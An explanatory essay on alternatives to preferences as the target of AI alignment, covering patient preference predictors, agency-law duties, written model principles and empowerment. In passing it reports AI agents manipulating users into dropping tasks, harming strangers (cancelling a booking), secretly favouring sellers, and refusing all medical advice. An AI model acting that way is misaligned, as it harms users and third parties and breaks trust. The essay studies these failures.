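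Earp and colleagues responded by proposing a personalised version, the P4. They would further train a language model on text by or about the patient, such as emails, social media posts, health records and answers to questions about treatment. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how certain she would be, and how she would want others to decide, including how far to involve her family. For the woman with the brain injury, it might predict that she would want to continue, even if most women of her age and background would not.

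Some critics say that a machine can't appreciate the reasons behind a patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that this sets a higher standard for machines than for people. If a husband accurately reports what his wife told him last week, doctors don't usually ask whether he understands why she felt that way.

The philosopher Jakob Mainz objects that patients may also care how others work out their wishes. A patient might not want a computer to infer her wishes from her old social media posts, for example. Earp and colleagues would let people choose which sources the system uses or refuse it altogether. Yudkowsky's proposal similarly includes in a person's volition only the desires she would want included.

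Other critics doubt that the P4 would be useful in practice. *Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that such models ignore the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships, and *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) proposes a different AI predictor instead. But in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made these decisions supported the idea, although a common view was that they, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. The other five would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

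The hardest problem is checking the predictions. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, acknowledge that nobody can confirm a prediction with a patient who dies, and that a patient who recovers may have changed too much for her answer to show what she would have said before. They therefore recommend comparing the P4 with human decision-makers on hypothetical cases and, where possible, asking people shortly before they lose the ability to decide. In April 2026, they were still working on their own prototype.

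Georg Starke, who had earlier criticised the P4, led the first test of a patient preference predictor that uses machine learning. His team used survey data on health and ageing from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine, 2025) describes three models. One used demographic data, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

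The partners were right about 58% of the time, according to *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a Code & Cure podcast about the study. Some partners answered that they didn't know, which may have lowered the score. The podcast also reports that facts such as age and sex predicted people's wishes better than their stated values did. That is a problem for the P4, whose main attraction is that it would rely on a patient's own values.

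The test also used survey answers from people who could still speak for themselves, and Starke's models were not language models trained on anyone's emails. The test therefore supports the general idea of predicting patients' wishes more than the P4 itself. Another researcher, at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, hopes to build models that are right about two-thirds of the time, according to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*. That would only match the 68% accuracy that Shalowitz and colleagues found when people made the predictions.

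Earp and colleagues report that two commentators, Ballantyne and Style, proposed using the P4 to draft a person's instructions while she can still correct them. This would avoid much of the problem, because she could delete a wrong guess about tube feeding or add a reason the model had missed, and her family and doctors would later have a document she had approved.

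## What could an agent aim at instead of a person's preferences?

An agent still takes someone's preferences as its target when it predicts what a patient would have chosen, or what a traveller would want if she knew the odds. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target. They would treat preferences as evidence and have the agent meet the standards of a role, such as that of a good assistant. Other possible targets are the duties the law places on human agents, principles developers write down, and the person's control over her own surroundings.

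### What a ranking leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the view they oppose "preferentist" and divide it into four theses:

- People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- A rational agent, human or artificial, maximises expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible results, weighted by their probability.
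- An AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences as far as possible.
- An AI system is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

Most approaches to alignment assume at least two of these. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the assumptions behind training on human feedback to the economic theory of revealed preference.

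One complaint is that a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it, just as the traveller's bookings didn't show why she stops in Cleveland. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore model a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by separate concepts, such as comfort or fairness, weighs these against one another where she can, and then chooses. They want agents to learn the concepts as well as the final choice, and think language models may already have learned rough versions of many of these concepts from text.

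### Choices without an exchange rate

The second step doesn't always succeed. In one of their examples, a person can stay in a democratic country, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better, but also not think they are equally good. Philosophers call values incommensurable when people have no common scale for comparing them.

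Being unable to rank two options is different from rating them equal, and a small improvement to one option can show the difference. Suppose the traveller has two job offers, one in Washington near her sister and one in Melbourne near her friends. If she rated them exactly equal, an extra $500 a year in Washington would make her prefer that job, but she may still be unable to decide. A utility function can't represent this because it gives each job a number. If neither number is higher, they are equal, and any improvement to one job must put it ahead.

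Defenders of expected utility reply that other people could exploit someone with gaps like this. Suppose she holds the Washington offer with the extra $500 a year. She has no preference between the cities, so she agrees to swap it for Melbourne. She then swaps Melbourne for the Washington job without the extra money, and has lost $500 a year for nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a simple rule that prevents this, which is never to accept an option worse than one she has already turned down. The rule excludes the second swap, and she can follow it without a rate of exchange between her sister and her friends.

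If an agent made up a number to fill the gap, it might steer her toward Washington before she had formed any preference. It would do better to describe what each job offers and let her choose.

The argument matters less for an agent that only books flights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give travel planning as an example of a narrow task in which people readily trade time against comfort, so they would not object to valuing the traveller's time at $15 an hour. They object to extending that kind of score to an agent that helps with everything.

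Giving such an agent a separate reward function for each task doesn't solve the problem. If it adds up its rewards across tasks, it has an incentive to persuade people to give it easier tasks, much as Williams and colleagues' booking assistant talked users out of their trips. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an agent that ranks outcomes within each sequence of tasks but has no preference between one sequence and another. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build such an agent at scale.

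### The standards of a role

Their alternative starts from how developers already train chatbots. Raters who compare two answers usually have to say which is more helpful, more truthful or less harmful. Someone with no interest in fishing can still judge which of two answers about fishing is more helpful. Developers call these judgments preferences, but the raters are assessing how well each answer meets a standard.

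For a general-purpose assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest four parts of that standard. A good assistant doesn't presume to know exactly what its user wants. It recognises that some choices are hard and helps her make them without pretending to know the best answer. It understands the values behind her requests and lets those values change without manipulating her. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to harm them. This last part would have stopped Andrew Bird's agent from cancelling a stranger's Pilates booking, without anyone having to work out how much the booking was worth to Bird.

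The standard an agent should aim at depends on its role. Someone who asks an adviser whether to move to Melbourne probably wants to hear objections, but someone who tells an assistant to book the removal van probably doesn't. The agent still has to learn what each user prefers, but it uses that information within limits that don't come from those preferences alone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the people affected should negotiate these limits and settle on ones nobody could reasonably reject. This is a form of contractualism, the view that moral rules get their authority from fair agreement. For example, a standard for booking agents would have to be acceptable to the customers, the businesses and the other people on the waiting list. They expect people to agree on a few limits more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. Where real negotiation is impractical, they would use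 the norms people would agree to if they could negotiate.

### What a human agent owes

Lawyers have spent centuries working out standards for people who act for others. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses the common law of agency, which developed through court decisions in England and America, as a guide to what AI agents should do. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies similar duties to the companies that develop AI, including a duty of care to find out what they need to know. If the traveller's agent owed her these duties, each would add a requirement to her request for the cheapest flight to Washington.

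| Duty | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Obedience within authority | use only the card she has offered, and ask before doing more than she has authorised |
| Reasonable interpretation | assume that she wants to arrive before the wedding, if the agent knows about it |
| Loyalty | ignore any commission that an airline would pay |
| Care | check how often passengers miss the connection |
| Disclosure | tell her that the ticket is nonrefundable before buying it |
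| Confidentiality | keep the airline from learning that she must be there by Saturday |

The law also limits an agent's power to pass the job on. A human agent can usually appoint someone else only if it is reasonable to believe that the principal consents, or in an emergency when the agent and principal can't communicate. AI agents can easily start other agents, so a rule like this could matter more for them than for estate agents.

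*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) turns five such duties into events that a program can check for in a negotiation log. An agent breaks its duty of loyalty if it accepts terms worse than its principal's limit, and its duty of confidentiality if it reveals that limit. When no acceptable deal exists, the right result is no deal. These definitions make the duties measurable but narrower. An agent that pays exactly its principal's limit passes the loyalty test, though the benchmark separately reports how much better it could have done.

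The law can't enforce an AI agent's duties the way it enforces a human agent's. The threat of a lawsuit helps keep a human agent loyal, but an AI agent has no money to lose. Developers could give an AI agent money and train it to care about keeping it, but as the philosopher Matthew Oliver points out in a passage Kolt quotes, that would create the conflict of interest the law tries to control. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they can't do the job, and a penalty doesn't make an agent more competent. The duty of disclosure is also hard to apply, because it covers what an agent knows, and researchers can't yet reliably establish what a language model knows.

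Loyalty raises a further problem, because a company usually stands between the agent and its user. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a shopping platform that secretly instructs its agent to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. A human agent who did this would be disloyal. But according to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a leading summary of American law, a computer program can't at present be a legal agent. It is a tool of whoever uses it, so any legal duty would have to fall on a person or a company. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) objects that discussions based on the common law leave out civil, religious and customary law.

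Kolt remarks that translating the duty of loyalty for AI agents is, on some level, the alignment problem itself, and doesn't present agency law as a ready-made target. A duty to act for the traveller's benefit rules out choosing the layover because somebody else profits from it, but doesn't determine how long a layover she would accept to save $120.

### Principles in writing

AI companies have written their own standards. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, but someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its argument rewritten. Anthropic also asks Claude to consider the goal behind a request, standards the person hasn't stated, her right to make decisions about her own life, and her long-term wellbeing.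 OpenAI's Model Spec directs models to consider the intent and context of an instruction as well as its wording and, on longer tasks, to stay within a scope the user has agreed to.

Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. Its "single overriding objective", quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, is that people keep meaningful control over AI. The models must never resist correction or shutdown and must treat any breach of the code as a failure, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under such a rule, Bird's agent should have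 told him it couldn't move him up the waiting list.

Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so the draft doesn't show whether the rule works. The company planned to revise it after a public consultation and use it to guide models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said one open question was whether an AI should respect a user's boundaries.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) criticise this whole approach, which they call "values-as-text". They imagine a student who asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam. A principle such as "be helpful" could support giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without the answers. If the developer adds "be safe" after an accident, the system may start refusing all medical advice, and nobody can predict how the two principles will combine in the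 next case. Free text also lets in things that aren't values. A contributor who writes "Family Values" may hold a considered position or only be showing which political side they are on.

This criticism applies more to a short list of principles than to Anthropic's document, which gives reasons and examples and explains how to weigh some considerations against others. Edelman and colleagues also argue from cases rather than measuring how inconsistently models apply written principles.

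In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether teaching reasons helps, using older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. This suggests that a model can apply explanations more widely than drilled answers.

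However, Jack Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true, since teaching reasons can work better than the alternatives and still fail often. So an agent that interprets the traveller's flight requests sensibly may not be as sensible with her pension.

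### Giving values a structure

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value roughly as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence. The restrictions apply to a value's form and leave its content to the people who hold it. For example, a system might accept only things that people consider part of living well, which would exclude "acquiring wealth" because people mostly want wealth for the sake of something else. The system might also count a new value as an improvement only if it corrects an error or omission in an old one.

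Klingefjord and colleagues built a system in which a language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The questions are about what people would pay attention to when deciding what to say to her, such as whether the words are kind or supportive. People who disagree about abortion may agree about much of this. A list of preferences would instead record which outcome each person recommends, and free-text answers might contain slogans such as "pro-choice" and "pro-life".

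Such a structure might help an agent interpret vague requests. Edelman and colleagues imagine a user who asks about health and means vitality and joy, though an assistant might assume she wants to live as long as possible. If the traveller asked for a healthy holiday, an agent that took health to mean vitality might plan a week of hiking, while one that took it to mean a long life might plan a week of medical tests.

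They admit that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples. Its restrictions also aren't neutral. For example, a man who grew up poor may see building up savings as part of a good life, and a system that treated this as only a means to something else would misrepresent him.

### Keeping her options open

All these proposals require the agent to work out what someone means or values. *AvE* (2020) tries to avoid that by having the agent increase a person's "empowerment", her ability to affect her surroundings. Such an agent might clear obstacles from someone's path without knowing where she is going.

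*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures empowerment by how much a person's current action reveals about what happens later, called mutual information. Suppose the traveller chooses each of four destinations equally often.

| What her choice changes | Information in her choice |
|---|---|
| each choice takes her somewhere different | 2 bits |
| two of the choices lead to the same place | 1.5 bits |
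| the agent has already bought a fixed ticket, so nothing changes | 0 bits |

The agent adds up these amounts over time, giving less weight to later ones, and tries to maximize the total. It doesn't need to know which destination she likes best.

The measure is called "effective" empowerment because it depends on how the person actually behaves, so options she would never use add nothing and options she rarely uses add very little. If she cancels one trip in 100, her choice between cancelling and going adds about 0.08 bits, even though being able to cancel could matter enormously to her on that occasion.

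The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, high empowerment guarantees a minimum for the square of the average reward people receive. The proof assumes that people follow the noisy-choice formula, that they can eventually reach every situation, that the agent looks far enough ahead, and that people's goals are spread evenly over all the possibilities. The traveller's goals aren't spread evenly, because she would much rather be at her sister's wedding than in most other places, and a guarantee about the average goal doesn't ensure that she gets there.

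In experiments, the method did better than earlier ones at clearing obstacles in simple grid worlds, and it also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied the idea to an assistant for programmers. The assistant writes code as long as another language model can readily predict it, then stops so the programmer can make the next real decision. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a standard assistant 78% of the time. A travel agent program built this way might fill in the traveller's passport details and let her choose the flight.

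Empowering one person can harm another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) found in simulations that when an agent increased one person's empowerment, it could reduce someone else's influence over their surroundings. Moving Bird up the waiting list similarly improved his chances of getting into the class and took away a stranger's. People also regularly want to give up options. A traveller who has decided to go to a wedding wants the trip settled, but an agent that values her options for their own sake might keep postponing the booking or pay more for flexibility than she thinks it is worth.

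### The case for keeping preferences

A defender of preferences can accept many of these criticisms. If "preference" covers everything a person cares about, it includes her promises, her duties and her wish to treat strangers fairly, so an agent that satisfied her preferences would respect all of these. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that a preference ranking still doesn't record the reasons behind it, and the agent needs those reasons in new situations. The defender's answer also depends on the person being decent, because her preferences won't protect strangers if she doesn't care what happens to them.

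Norms also have to come from people. To find out what a good assistant does, developers must collect judgments, ratings or interviews, which have many of the same flaws as other human signals. If developers rely on what people would hypothetically agree to, they have to predict how a large number of people would judge a standard under fair conditions that never existed. That could be harder than predicting what one traveller would choose if she knew the odds. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also remains, because an observer needs assumptions about people to tell a norm they accept from a habit they put up with.

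Someone must also interpret the norms. An assistant that should respect a person's autonomy and attend to her long-term wellbeing must decide what to do when she orders a first-class upgrade that she expects to regret. If it always puts one value first, it is ranking values on her behalf. If it weighs them case by case, it needs to know how much each matters, and her own preferences are an obvious source of evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that preferences remain informative about a person's values, so in practice the two sides may build agents that collect much the same information.

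The disagreement matters most when a norm overrides the person the agent serves. Before Congress banned the practice in 1974, many American banks would lend to a married woman only if her husband signed too. An agent that met the accepted banking standards of the time would have asked for his signature, whatever she wanted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that social norms can be oppressive, and a contractualist would say that women could reasonably have rejected this one. But the bankers presumably thought it was reasonable, and an agent trained on their judgments would probably have agreed with them. An agent that took the woman's own preferences as its target would at least have tried to get her what she wanted.
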